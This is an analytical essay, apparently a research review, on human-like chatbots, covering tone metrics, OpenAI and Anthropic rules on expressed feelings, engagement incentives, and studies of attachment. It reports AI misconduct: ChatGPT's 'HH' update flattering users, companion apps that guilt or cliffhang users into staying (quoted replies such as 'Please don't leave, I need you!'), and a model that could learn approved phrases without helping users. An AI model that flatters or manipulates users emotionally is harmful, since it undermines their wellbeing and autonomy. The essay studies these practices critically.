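| "I'll always be here for you." | a relationship | "Asking her is the quickest way to find out. You could write, 'That's three times now. Is everything OK?'" |

The rewrite acknowledges the user's disappointment and is more useful than the original. It also sounds a bit like a leaflet, and someone who wanted company more than advice might close the app.

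Rewriting a chatbot's replies cannot remove human-likeness completely. In about 80% of the 700 replies in the study, at least one of the two participants judging the reply found something human-like. Participants also saw signs of a mind in wording about certainty, such as "maybe" and "Confidence: 100%".

### Measuring tone and preferences

Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, developed an automatic score for how human-like a text's tone is. Their measure, HumT, uses GPT-2, an early language model that can estimate how probable a string of words is. For a text *s*, it is roughly:

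HumT(*s*) = log [ (P("He said *s*") + P("She said *s*")) / P("It said *s*") ]

A score above zero means GPT-2 assigns a higher probability to the text coming from a "he" or "she" than from an "it". "Hello!" scores above zero and computer code scores below zero. The researchers found that the scores broadly matched the judgments of four people.

They then applied HumT to datasets in which people had compared replies to the same prompt. Across hundreds of thousands of examples, the replies people preferred were less human-like on average. The differences were small, and the largest was about 4%, in PRISM, a dataset with many questions about values. For greetings, the preferred replies were 3% more human-like, but that difference could be due to chance.

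This doesn't prove that users dislike a human-like tone in itself, because the replies differed in other ways. In one published example, a user asks how to make some code asynchronous. One model replies "No problem, I can help you with that!", while the other starts explaining how. The second reply is less human-like, but also the only one that answers the question.

Comparing two versions of one model is fairer. Cheng and colleagues trained a version of Meta's Llama 3, which they call DumT, on 500 pairs of replies chosen so that the preferred reply was also the less human-like one. DumT's replies had a less human-like tone than the original model's, and it scored higher overall on a standard set of tests. It scored lower on the chat section, where the answers marked correct tended to be more human-like.

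The researchers then picked 500 prompts on which DumT's reply was noticeably less human-like and asked people to choose between the models. People preferred DumT for 40% of prompts and the original for 36%, a difference that isn't statistically significant. Those who chose DumT liked its concise, informative replies, and one disliked "the AI implying that it's sorry". Those who chose the original called it friendly and engaging. Users of general-purpose chatbots therefore seem to lose little from a less human-like tone, though the result doesn't show that most of them want one.

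Imitating a person can also backfire. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), participants saw a chatbot called Day as having some agency because it remembered things and suggested actions, but they often lost trust in it when it mimicked a human.

### Objections and replies

Designers can make a chatbot seem less like a person, even if they can't remove the impression entirely. Users found Gemini less human-like when Ibrahim and colleagues had it show fewer human-like behaviours. Defenders of human-like chatbots can fairly ask what such changes would achieve, since people personify even cars and thunderclouds. Cooperman (2026) admits in *Artificial Intimacy* that she has named every car she ever drove, and gives Turkle's reply that this is "a projection of personhood onto the inanimate". But a car's owner does all the imagining, because the car can't tell her that it missed her, as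 a chatbot can.

The objection that isolated people need warmth is harder to answer. De Freitas and colleagues found that a caring chatbot reduced loneliness far more than an impersonal assistant did. Cheng and colleagues measured preferences mostly in general-purpose use, and they acknowledge that people favour more empathetic language when they want emotional support. Turkle replies that governments have cut funding for therapy and social support, and that technology companies now offer chatbots as a cure for a loneliness crisis they made worse. She may be right about the causes, but lonely people need help before that funding could be restored.

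A better reply is that most of these critics object to false claims about an inner life, not to kindness. But in practice, removing those claims may also make a chatbot less kind. Cheng and colleagues found that human-like tone was strongly correlated with social closeness (0.87, where 1 is a perfect correlation) and moderately correlated with warmth (0.45). They used GPT-2 to estimate all of these qualities, which may have inflated the correlations. Even so, a developer who trains a model to sound less human should check separately whether it has also become colder.

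Another objection to Suleyman's position is that it prejudges whether machines could be conscious. He writes that AIs "cannot be people", but also that the science of detecting consciousness in machines is in its infancy. If a future system could suffer, training it to deny having feelings would suppress an obvious warning. The best reply is that a chatbot's training shapes what it says about itself, so its statements are poor evidence in either direction and researchers will need other evidence anyway.

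A chatbot can also avoid both claiming and denying that it has feelings. That is more honest than the stock denial of consciousness that Suleyman suggests, though the Dawkins case shows that admitting uncertainty can still encourage belief. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) treats personhood as a status that a society confers, with particular rights and responsibilities. On that view, people could decline to treat today's chatbots as persons without first settling whether they are conscious, and could change their minds if better evidence appeared.

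## The middle course: warm in manner, with no claim to an inner life

OpenAI and Anthropic both want a general assistant that is pleasant to talk to and honest about being a machine, but they disagree about how much it may say about itself.

### Warmth without selfhood

Joanne Jang set out OpenAI's position in June 2025, in *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*. She separated the question of whether a model is conscious from the question of how conscious it seems to users. She thought nobody could settle the first scientifically without a test that could prove the claim false. OpenAI gave priority to the second because social scientists can study it by observing users and because it affects users most directly.

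Jang acknowledged that how alive a model feels depends a lot on OpenAI's choices in post-training. She wrote that a model deliberately shaped to appear conscious might pass virtually any test for consciousness. A developer therefore can't easily treat its chatbot's apparent inner life as an accident. But the developer's control is incomplete, because training choices also have unintended effects, as Jang noted. Two months before she wrote, OpenAI had withdrawn an update that made GPT-4o too flattering.

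She distinguished between being approachable and implying an inner life. ChatGPT may use words like "think", apologise for a mistake, and answer "I'm doing well" when asked how it is. OpenAI doesn't want to give it an invented backstory, romantic interests, a fear of death or a drive to preserve itself, because these would invite "unhealthy dependence and confusion". The last two could do particular harm, since a user who thinks a chatbot fears death may feel cruel for deleting it.

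When a user asks ChatGPT whether it is conscious, it is supposed to explain that there is no agreed definition or test of consciousness and invite discussion. In 2025 it often just said no, which Jang counted as a failure to follow the guidance. OpenAI's rule forbids the model to present itself as having feelings but does not require it to deny being conscious. Suleyman's is stricter, since he wants a chatbot to present itself only as an AI.

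### The two rulebooks

OpenAI publishes the rules for its models in a document called the Model Spec. In October 2026 it reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (2026), written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith.

The companies differ most over feelings. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic is unsure whether Claude has "some kind of consciousness or moral status", and cares about its "psychological security, sense of self, and well-being" partly for Claude's own sake. If Claude has something like emotions, Anthropic wants it to be able to express them in suitable settings, with professional restraint, rather than hide them. Jang called her approach "warmth without selfhood". Claude may be doing what Anthropic wants when it tells a user it found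 her question fascinating, but ChatGPT breaks OpenAI's rule if it describes its feelings at any length.

In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic reasonably fears training a model to conceal its internal states. But it also declines to treat Claude's statements about its consciousness as evidence, because training shapes them. Few users will know to discount these statements. Dawkins, for example, did not, and even a careful reply impressed him.

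OpenAI and Anthropic are closer on emotional reliance. In October 2025 OpenAI made supporting users' real-world relationships an explicit goal of the Spec. Anthropic wants Claude to give emotional support while helping the person find other support, and it accepts reliance that the person would endorse on reflection. That test is sensible for someone who wants working code without learning to program. It works less well for attachment, because a user who has dropped her friends for a chatbot may sincerely endorse that choice.

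Anthropic also distrusts fixed rules in this area. According to The Decoder, the company's example of a rule that can backfire is always recommending professional help when a conversation turns emotional. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Spec (2025) also left room for judgment, saying the model should suggest further support "when appropriate", but its instructions were more detailed. The model should help a distressed user feel heard without pretending to know what she is going through, and should never quit the conversation. It should also affirm her feelings but not an unfounded belief. If she writes that newscasters can read her thoughts, a good reply takes her experience seriously and asks whether the newscasters ever fail to mention what she was thinking.

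Anthropic doesn't want Claude to flatter people or try to maximise their use of it. It wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to because the friendship does them good. In a study of how people use Claude for support, Anthropic also warned that business incentives could lead AI systems to exploit users' emotions. OpenAI approaches the same problem through human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The new Model Spec also warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". OpenAI maintains that it can train warmth and flattery separately.

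Both companies allow role-play. Anthropic doesn't count it as lying when Claude speaks as a character in a game the user has set up. But Claude must never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know, even when another company has given it a different name and personality. OpenAI's 2025 Spec let developers give the model a human-like persona, but forbade the model to lie about being an AI unless the user had asked it to. Both rules let a user choose the illusion but prevent a company from imposing it on her. OpenAI is more restrictive with teenagers, and in August 2026 it clarified the Spec's principles on "appropriate relational interactions" with them, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026).

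The October 2026 revision also removed most of the Spec's guidance on style. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found the versions similar in practice but regretted the loss of passages about kindness and loving humanity, writing that "Loving humanity is not a 'style' to then retire". He thinks the contrast with Anthropic, which emphasises character over rules, has if anything widened. The "care" that OpenAI kept means attending to people's circumstances, following social and professional norms, and doing reliable work. A model can do all of that without professing affection for anyone, so the change fits Jang's approach well.

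These documents describe how the companies want their chatbots to behave, but the chatbots don't always behave that way. According to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec. Most of the Spec's rules are also defaults that users and developers can change, so a companion app built on an OpenAI model may behave quite differently from ChatGPT.

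### Testing for emotional reliance

To check whether a model follows such rules, a developer has to turn them into something it can count. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how OpenAI does this. The company wrote a guide to good and bad replies in conversations that suggest emotional reliance, and had outside clinicians review its definitions. The guide distinguishes healthy use from signs that someone is exclusively attached to the model at the expense of their relationships, wellbeing or obligations. OpenAI then trained the model to give better replies and measured the results.

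OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users, or about 1,500 in every million, showed possible signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT, as did 0.03% of messages. It warned that such rare cases are hard to count. For example, if a detector found all 1,500 users but also wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the others, it would add about 1,000 false alarms. The detector could also miss people, since a user may neglect her friends for ChatGPT without mentioning it in a message.

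OpenAI judged the updated GPT-5 in three ways.

| Who or what judged the replies | Conversations | Earlier model | Result for the updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, estimating from recent use | real ones | GPT-5, August 2025 | about 80% fewer replies that broke the guidelines |
| Clinicians | challenging ones (507 replies) | GPT-4o | 42% fewer undesired replies |
| Automated grader | more than 1,000 challenging ones | GPT-5, August 2025 | 97% compliant, up from 50% |

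On the automated test, failures fell from 50% to 3%, a drop of 94%. The clinicians saw a much smaller improvement. The choice of earlier model probably doesn't explain the gap. The clinicians compared the update with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already said was worse than the August GPT-5 at avoiding unhealthy reliance, so they should have seen a larger improvement. They may have judged harder conversations, or the automated grader may be more lenient.

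The clinicians weren't a perfect standard either. Across the mental health topics in the report, they agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of replies, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses.

The bigger problem is that OpenAI defined the desired behaviour, trained the model to produce it and built the grader that checked for it. A model could learn to produce the approved phrases without making any user less dependent. None of the three measures measured whether users later slept better or saw more of their friends. The results are good evidence that ChatGPT's replies changed as OpenAI wanted, but weak evidence that its users became better off.

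OpenAI published baseline results in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a supplement to the model's safety report, and added emotional reliance to the standard tests for future releases. That should make a decline easier to spot, although OpenAI cautions that it may change its methods, which would make scores from different years hard to compare.

### "Will you miss me?"

Suppose a user has spent an hour telling a chatbot about a bad week at work. She mentions that her sister is visiting tomorrow, then types "goodnight, will you miss me?" These invented answers show how a chatbot might reply under each position.

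| Position | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| A companion that presents itself as a person | "So much! I'll be counting the hours until you're back." |
| Suleyman's rule | "No, I'm an AI. Your plan for Monday is saved in this chat. Goodnight." |
| OpenAI's approach | "Goodnight! I won't be sitting here missing you, so log off with a clear conscience. Have a lovely time with your sister." |
| Anthropic's approach | "I don't think so, since I'm not running while you're away. Whether I feel anything during a chat is harder to say, but I did find your week interesting. Enjoy seeing your sister." |

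An ordinary chatbot generates text only when it receives a message, so it does not notice overnight that she has gone. The companion's answer is therefore false whatever one believes about machine consciousness, and the other three can say no without resolving that debate.

The case is borderline because Jang allows small talk. If ChatGPT may say "I'm doing well", it isn't obvious why it can't say "I'll miss you too". The best reason is that "I'm doing well" is a set reply to "how are you?" that nobody acts on, whereas someone who hears that she will be missed may feel she ought to come back.

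The right answer also depends on the user's situation. If the user has set up a story in which the chatbot plays a sailor's wife, "I'll miss you" is just a line in the story. If the user is joking, a reminder to value human friends would be preachy. But if the user has cancelled plans three nights in a row to stay in and chat, OpenAI's guide calls for that reminder. The new Spec includes guidance on using memories and past conversations to understand what people want, which could help the model tell these users apart, but memory is also one of Suleyman's ingredients for making an AI seem conscious.

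### Where the line is hard to hold

A chatbot may keep to this middle course early in a conversation and depart from it later. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Ibrahim and colleagues found that a chatbot that shows one human-like behaviour becomes more likely to show others in its next message, which could make the problem worse. OpenAI later reported that its models stayed more than 95% reliable in long conversations chosen for their difficulty, but that result covered self-harm and suicide, not emotional reliance. OpenAI has since developed tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. Even these tests may not show how talking to the same chatbot every night for a year affects someone.

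Small talk causes problems beyond the goodnight case, because OpenAI's own sample answers imply feelings. In the 2025 Spec, a user writes that he has lost his job, can't pay his rent and wants to know where to buy rope. The recommended reply includes "I'm concerned about your safety". In another example, a user prefers talking to AI over people, and ChatGPT says it is "really glad" that she enjoys their conversations. Jang defends such phrases as ordinary courtesies and says that constant reminders that the chatbot has no feelings would be distracting. She points out that people say "please" to ChatGPT without being confused about what it is. Her defence works for "I'm doing well", but it is less convincing for the man asking about rope, who may take comfort from the reply only if he believes that something is concerned about him. OpenAI may still be right to prefer this reply to a colder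 one that he would ignore, but then it is accepting a small pretence because it could save a life.

The strongest objection is that people can become attached to a chatbot that never claims to have a self. Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026) argue in *Tool or Companion?* that apparently empathic replies lead people to treat even general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude as social beings, and that designs with warmth and personality encourage this. Their paper draws on existing research rather than a new trial, but Jang concedes much of the point, writing that even users who are certain that AI isn't conscious can form deep emotional attachments. If so, removing false claims about an inner life may do little to prevent dependence, though it makes a chatbot more honest.

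Supporters of the middle course can reply that it doesn't rely on honesty alone, because the chatbot also encourages users to see other people. OpenAI's answer to the user who prefers AI shows how awkward this is in practice. ChatGPT tells her that she deserves connection with others too, then asks what makes talking to it feel easier. A therapist might ask the same question, but it also gives her a reason to continue the conversation with ChatGPT.

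## Does the business reward human-likeness?

OpenAI wants ChatGPT to encourage some users to reconnect with their friends, even though they won't be using ChatGPT while they're out with them. Companies track return visits closely and tend to keep whatever brings people back. This can make a chatbot steadily more endearing even if nobody at the company wants lonely people to become attached to it.

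### Selection without intent

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that when the company post-trains a new version of ChatGPT, it scores the model's replies with several "reward signals", including whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal matters a lot, because giving more to users' approval leaves less for the other signals.

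OpenAI then makes a second selection among the finished candidate models. It runs automatic tests on them, has experienced staff chat with them, and gives the promising ones to a small share of users in an A/B test. In that test, it compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between replies shown side by side, and usage patterns.

Suppose a company tests two versions of a chatbot, each on 100,000 people, that differ only in how they greet a returning user. One writes "Hello again", and the other writes "I was wondering how your interview went!" If 60% of the first group and 61% of the second come back the next day, the difference is too large to put down to chance, so the company keeps the second greeting. The staff may think of it as good manners. After a dozen such decisions, and without anyone intending to build a companion, the company has a chatbot that remembers what users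 tell it, asks about their lives, sympathises and seems glad to see them.

### Subscriptions, advertising and business customers

The strength of this pressure depends on who pays. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) argues that advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases all reward companies for keeping people engaged. This is clearest for advertising, since every extra minute is another chance to show an ad. OpenAI brought ads to ChatGPT's Free and Go plans in February 2026, according to AI News Hub's *OpenAI Pulls GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and More in Major ChatGPT Model Shift* (2026).

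With a flat monthly subscription, by contrast, a user pays the same whether she chats for ten minutes a day or three hours, but the three hours cost the company much more in computing. The most profitable subscriber would hate to cancel but doesn't talk much. Attachment makes people reluctant to cancel, but it probably also makes them talk more.

Many business customers don't want users to get attached to a chatbot. A bank that buys one to answer questions about overdrafts wants people to get their answer and leave. Other businesses sell companionship, and they pass their incentives on to whoever supplies the model. Replika was once such a customer of OpenAI, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. In 2020, OpenAI's staff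 argued about whether to allow this use. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, was among those who thought it risky, while others said adults should be free to do what they wanted. The two companies eventually stopped working together.

### The version called HH

In early 2023, OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT, said this was controversial because researchers were used to judging their work by how impressive it was and didn't see why usage mattered. By April 2025, the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure of success.

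That month, OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers made many candidates and narrowed them to the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. According to four employees, users in A/B tests preferred the replies of a candidate that staff called "HH" and were more likely to return to it daily.

OpenAI also had a team called Model Behavior, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone and gave new versions a "vibe check". A member of the team said that HH felt off because it was too eager to prolong the conversation and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy, its tendency to flatter and agree with users when it shouldn't.

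In OpenAI's account, by contrast, some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was "slightly" off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. The two accounts may describe different groups of staff, or OpenAI may have meant only its formal testing. In both accounts, OpenAI trusted favourable numbers over unfavourable impressions.

OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday, 25 April, and Altman said it had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users soon complained of absurd flattery. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday night and began withdrawing the update on Monday.

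OpenAI's investigation found that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable replies. Together with other changes, including some to memory, this weakened the main signal that had been restraining sycophancy. OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It promised to add a sycophancy test and to let concerns about a model's personality block a release even when the A/B results looked good.

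After the withdrawal, OpenAI went back to a March version called "GG", which Altman also considered too sycophantic. An older version would have been less flattering, but OpenAI didn't want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, nine of whom went to hospital and three of whom died. Several families have sued OpenAI. We can't tell from such cases how often ChatGPT caused a crisis, but they are a reason to doubt that a rise in return visits is good news.

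The users who complained about HH were OpenAI's most vocal and may not have been typical. OpenAI has published nothing to show that usage fell during the few days HH was available. People in the A/B test liked HH, and it might have kept winning if OpenAI had cared only about return visits. The complaints therefore don't establish that users in general rejected HH or that the market corrected the mistake.

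### The protest over GPT-5

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, and restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. OpenAI later explained that some of these subscribers preferred GPT-4o's manner and some wanted more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to GPT-5.

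The safer model may have hurt OpenAI's business. In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. According to employees who saw the announcement, he said the new version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo included a goal to raise daily users by 5% by year's end. Altman promised a friendlier ChatGPT the same month.

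Turley's message is the best available evidence of how safer versions affect usage, but it is weak. It is a manager's impression, with no figure for how many people left or used ChatGPT less. Competitors were also improving, so growth could have slowed even if GPT-5 had been as effusive as its predecessor. The message does show that the product's head believed making it safer had made it less appealing, and companies act on such beliefs.

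OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes that some people had become attached to it. Since August, only paying subscribers had been able to use GPT-4o, and they had to select it instead of the default, so the figure understates how many people would have liked to keep it. ChatGPT also had hundreds of millions of daily users, so 0.1% was several hundred thousand people. Still, most users either liked the newer models well enough or didn't care which one they had.

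Some of the rest tried to rebuild GPT-4o themselves. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described their efforts shortly before the model was retired. OpenAI had made this easier by continuing to sell developers access to the model. A company can therefore remove a risky manner of talking from its own chatbot and still earn money when other people use that manner elsewhere.

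### Keeping people from saying goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues studied what happens when users say goodbye, a moment when a companion app can easily prolong the conversation. People often close an app without a word, but some say goodbye to a chatbot as they would to a person. In three sets of conversations, the share that included a farewell ranged from 11.5% to 23.2%. Farewells were more common in longer conversations, so they often come from the most engaged users.

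The researchers then audited six companion apps. They had GPT-4o play a user, exchange four messages with the app's chatbot and say goodbye. Two of the researchers read the replies to 1,200 farewells, 200 per app, and looked for emotional pressure to stay. They found it in 59% of PolyBuzz's replies, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.AI's and 13.5% of Chai's, an average of 37.4% across these five. They found none in the replies from the sixth app, Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, which is a type of company that commits itself to a social purpose as well as profit.

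To measure the effect, the researchers built a companion chatbot and had 1,161 adults chat with it for 15 minutes. Each participant then sent a goodbye, received one of six replies, and could leave or continue for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange from an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time | Extra messages | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
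|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and says "No, you're not going." | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

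All five manipulative replies kept people longer. The effects were large as multiples, but even the most successful reply added less than a minute and a half. Curiosity explained much of the effect of "one more thing", while the other replies provoked some people into answering angrily. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Among 250 people who kept writing, three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. Some 43% were polite about it, and one reassured the chatbot, "You have been more than enough".

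The backlash varied just as much. Replies that claimed to need the user or pretended to use force made people much more likely to say they would quit and that the company deserved to be sued. The "One more thing" cliffhanger kept people longest and produced no measurable backlash. A company that ran A/B tests on farewells and tracked complaints as well as usage would therefore probably reject the clingy replies and keep the cliffhanger, which would make the app less creepy but still hard to leave.

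The experiments are limited because the participants were paid, most had no existing relationship with the chatbot, and saying one would quit an imaginary app is different from quitting. The audit also doesn't show why the apps behave this way. A developer may have asked for the clinginess, or the model may have learned it from ratings or from fiction. De Freitas and colleagues leave the question open. Flourish's record shows that a companion app doesn't have to respond to goodbyes this way.

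### When attachment becomes expensive

The attachment that makes users willing to pay for a chatbot can also make ordinary product changes distressing. De Freitas and colleagues describe users' reactions as grief-like after Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that when Replika had earlier begun charging for erotic messages, distressed users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal tendencies. OpenAI encountered the same problem when it withdrew GPT-4o.

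Character.AI is the clearest case of heavy use that didn't pay. Two former Google researchers founded it in 2021, and users could talk to Harry Potter, Elon Musk or characters they had invented. In March 2023, the company raised $150 million at a $1 billion valuation. Its users spent longer on its website that year than ChatGPT's users spent on ChatGPT's, according to *一家AI明星公司申请破产* (刘, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. In August 2024, Google paid about $2.7 billion to license the company's technology and rehire its founders.

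Later that year, a mother in Florida sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had formed a romantic relationship with one of its characters. More families then sued. In October 2025, the company announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended chats by 25 November (Bloomberg Government, *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*, 2025). It settled several of the lawsuits in early 2026.

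Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, citing "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). The next day, its chief executive, Colin Adams, gave the court a sworn account of its finances. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Character.AI had about 12 million monthly users, who spent an average of two hours a day on it. In August 2026, it earned $2.8 million from subscriptions and $2.5 million from advertising, but it was losing $8–9 million a month.

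That revenue comes to about 44 cents per monthly user. Computing alone cost $56.1 million in the first eight months of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). That is about 58 cents per user per month. The company had already cut its computing bill by moving to cheaper hardware and adapting freely available models instead of building its own.

The lawsuits and restrictions therefore weren't the whole problem. Koebler (2026) writes in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the company partly blamed its legal costs but conceded that the business would have been unsustainable without them. The effect of the limits on minors is hard to assess. An earlier chief executive had claimed over 20 million monthly users, at 75 minutes a day, but Adams didn't specify whether his own figures came from before or after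 the limits. Monthly advertising revenue grew fivefold between July 2025 and August 2026 despite the loss of teenage users.

Rijo notes that the legal trouble scared off investors, and a company that loses money every month needs them. Larger companies can keep raising money or subsidise a chatbot from their other businesses, so they can keep selecting for engagement for years before having to show that doing so is profitable.

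The collapse didn't remove the product either. At an auction in early December 2026, a new company, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, won the app, brand and models with a bid of more than $32 million, and Disney won a non-exclusive licence to some of the technology for $20 million. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) states that the app will keep running and that existing users will keep their characters and chat histories. The sale excludes under-18s' accounts. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general had tried to block a sale and that the investment firm Octave Advisors backs the buyer. The court has scheduled a hearing on both deals for 7 and 8 December.

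Smirks and Pangs opened with an offer of $10 million, so other bidders evidently saw some value in a companion app with millions of devoted users. But the winning price was about 3% of the company's 2023 valuation.

### Human-likeness, flattery or novelty?

These cases show that companies reward engagement, but they are weaker evidence that companies are rewarded for human-likeness. HH differed from earlier versions in several ways at once. It flattered people more, tried harder to prolong conversations and came with changes to memory. Flattery is the most likely reason for its success, given OpenAI's findings about the thumbs-up ratings and other research showing that people like being agreed with. A chatbot could flatter users without claiming to have feelings.

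The protest over GPT-5 is better evidence that some people value a chatbot's personality. Users had a newer model and asked for GPT-4o back, and some described the change as losing a friend. But GPT-4o was both warm and sycophantic, and the protest doesn't show which of these users missed. Habit probably played a part too, since people also complain when a company redesigns a map or an email program.

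The farewell experiments separate the possibilities a little better, and they suggest that more human-likeness doesn't always mean more engagement. "I need you" makes the most direct claim to an inner life, yet it was among the least effective replies and put people off the app. The most effective reply used a cliffhanger, as television writers have for decades. Human-likeness may still have helped, because people who answered politely were treating the chatbot as someone they could offend. But the experiments didn't test the same tricks without a human-like character, so we can't tell how much it helped.

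For general assistants, there is weak evidence that the business does not reward human-likeness. Cheng and colleagues found that people were about as likely to choose a model trained to sound less human as the original. However, their participants judged single replies, and someone who finds a chatty reply tiresome at first might come to value the chatbot's company after a month.

Novelty is harder to rule out, because an A/B test lasting days or weeks can't distinguish a lasting preference from initial enthusiasm, and first impressions tend to overstate how much people will like a chatbot later. De Freitas and colleagues note that companion apps often have sessions as long as video games do but lose many of their users over time. This suggests that much of the appeal fades, though a minority may become more attached as others leave. A company that earns most of its money from that minority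 would have a strong reason to keep them attached, even if the typical user had lost interest.

There is good evidence that optimizing chatbots for approval and return visits can lead to flattery, and reasonable evidence that a warm personality keeps some users. There is little evidence that claiming to be a person or to have feelings makes money by itself. A company could test this by randomly giving subscribers one of two versions, equally accurate and equally willing to disagree, only one of which claims to have feelings, and comparing renewals after a year. The large companies have enough users to run such a trial, but none seems to have published one.

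## Does human-likeness make people dependent?

A week-long A/B test shows a company which version of a chatbot people prefer. But dependence may take longer to develop, and people can come to want something they no longer enjoy very much. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) therefore followed people for a month. To test whether a chatbot's manner changes how attached people become, they randomly assigned participants to versions that varied in how relationship-seeking they were. A more relationship-seeking chatbot tried harder to build a social bond through self-disclosure, claimed feelings and signs of personal investment in the user.

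### A dial for relationship-seeking

Before a language model produces a word, it represents the conversation as long lists of numbers and transforms them in a series of layers. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add at one of those layers to make the replies show more of a chosen trait. Kirk and colleagues had language models write thousands of pairs of replies, each with one relationship-seeking reply and one relationship-avoiding reply. They adjusted the vector until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made them less likely.

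If *h* is the model's own list of numbers and *v* is the steering vector, the steered model carries on with:

*h* + λ*v*

When the multiplier λ is 0, the model (the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1) behaves as usual. At +1 it is warm and sociable and may claim feelings or experiences, and at −1 it is cold and formal. The trial set λ to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

The researchers used steering rather than five different prompts because users can persuade a model to abandon its prompt. When simulated users asked for a different manner halfway through a conversation, prompted models shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point. In a preliminary experiment, 297 people confirmed that steering worked and that the replies stayed coherent. But the model also became much more sycophantic as λ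 rose, so flattery, rather than relationship-seeking, may explain some of the results.

For the main trial, the researchers recruited 2,028 British adults who matched the census on age, gender and race. About 400 people used each setting. Participants chatted for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 91% of those who started finished. The researchers also randomly assigned participants to discuss either personal and emotional topics or British government policy, and to use a chatbot that either did or didn't remember earlier conversations.

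Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again about a month later. The researchers drew them from the same pool but didn't randomly assign people to the two studies, so comparisons between the studies are weaker than comparisons within each one.

### What a month did

The table compares the two relationship-seeking settings with the two relationship-avoiding ones. All the scales run from 0 to 100, except for the health measures.

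| Outcome | Difference with relationship-seeking AI |
|---|---|
| How engaging it was, averaged over the month | +7.4 points |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 points |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 points (not reliable) |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 points |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 points |
| Relying on it for advice and problems | +2.7 points |
| Intending to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
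| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 points |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health | +0.04 standard deviations (not reliable) |

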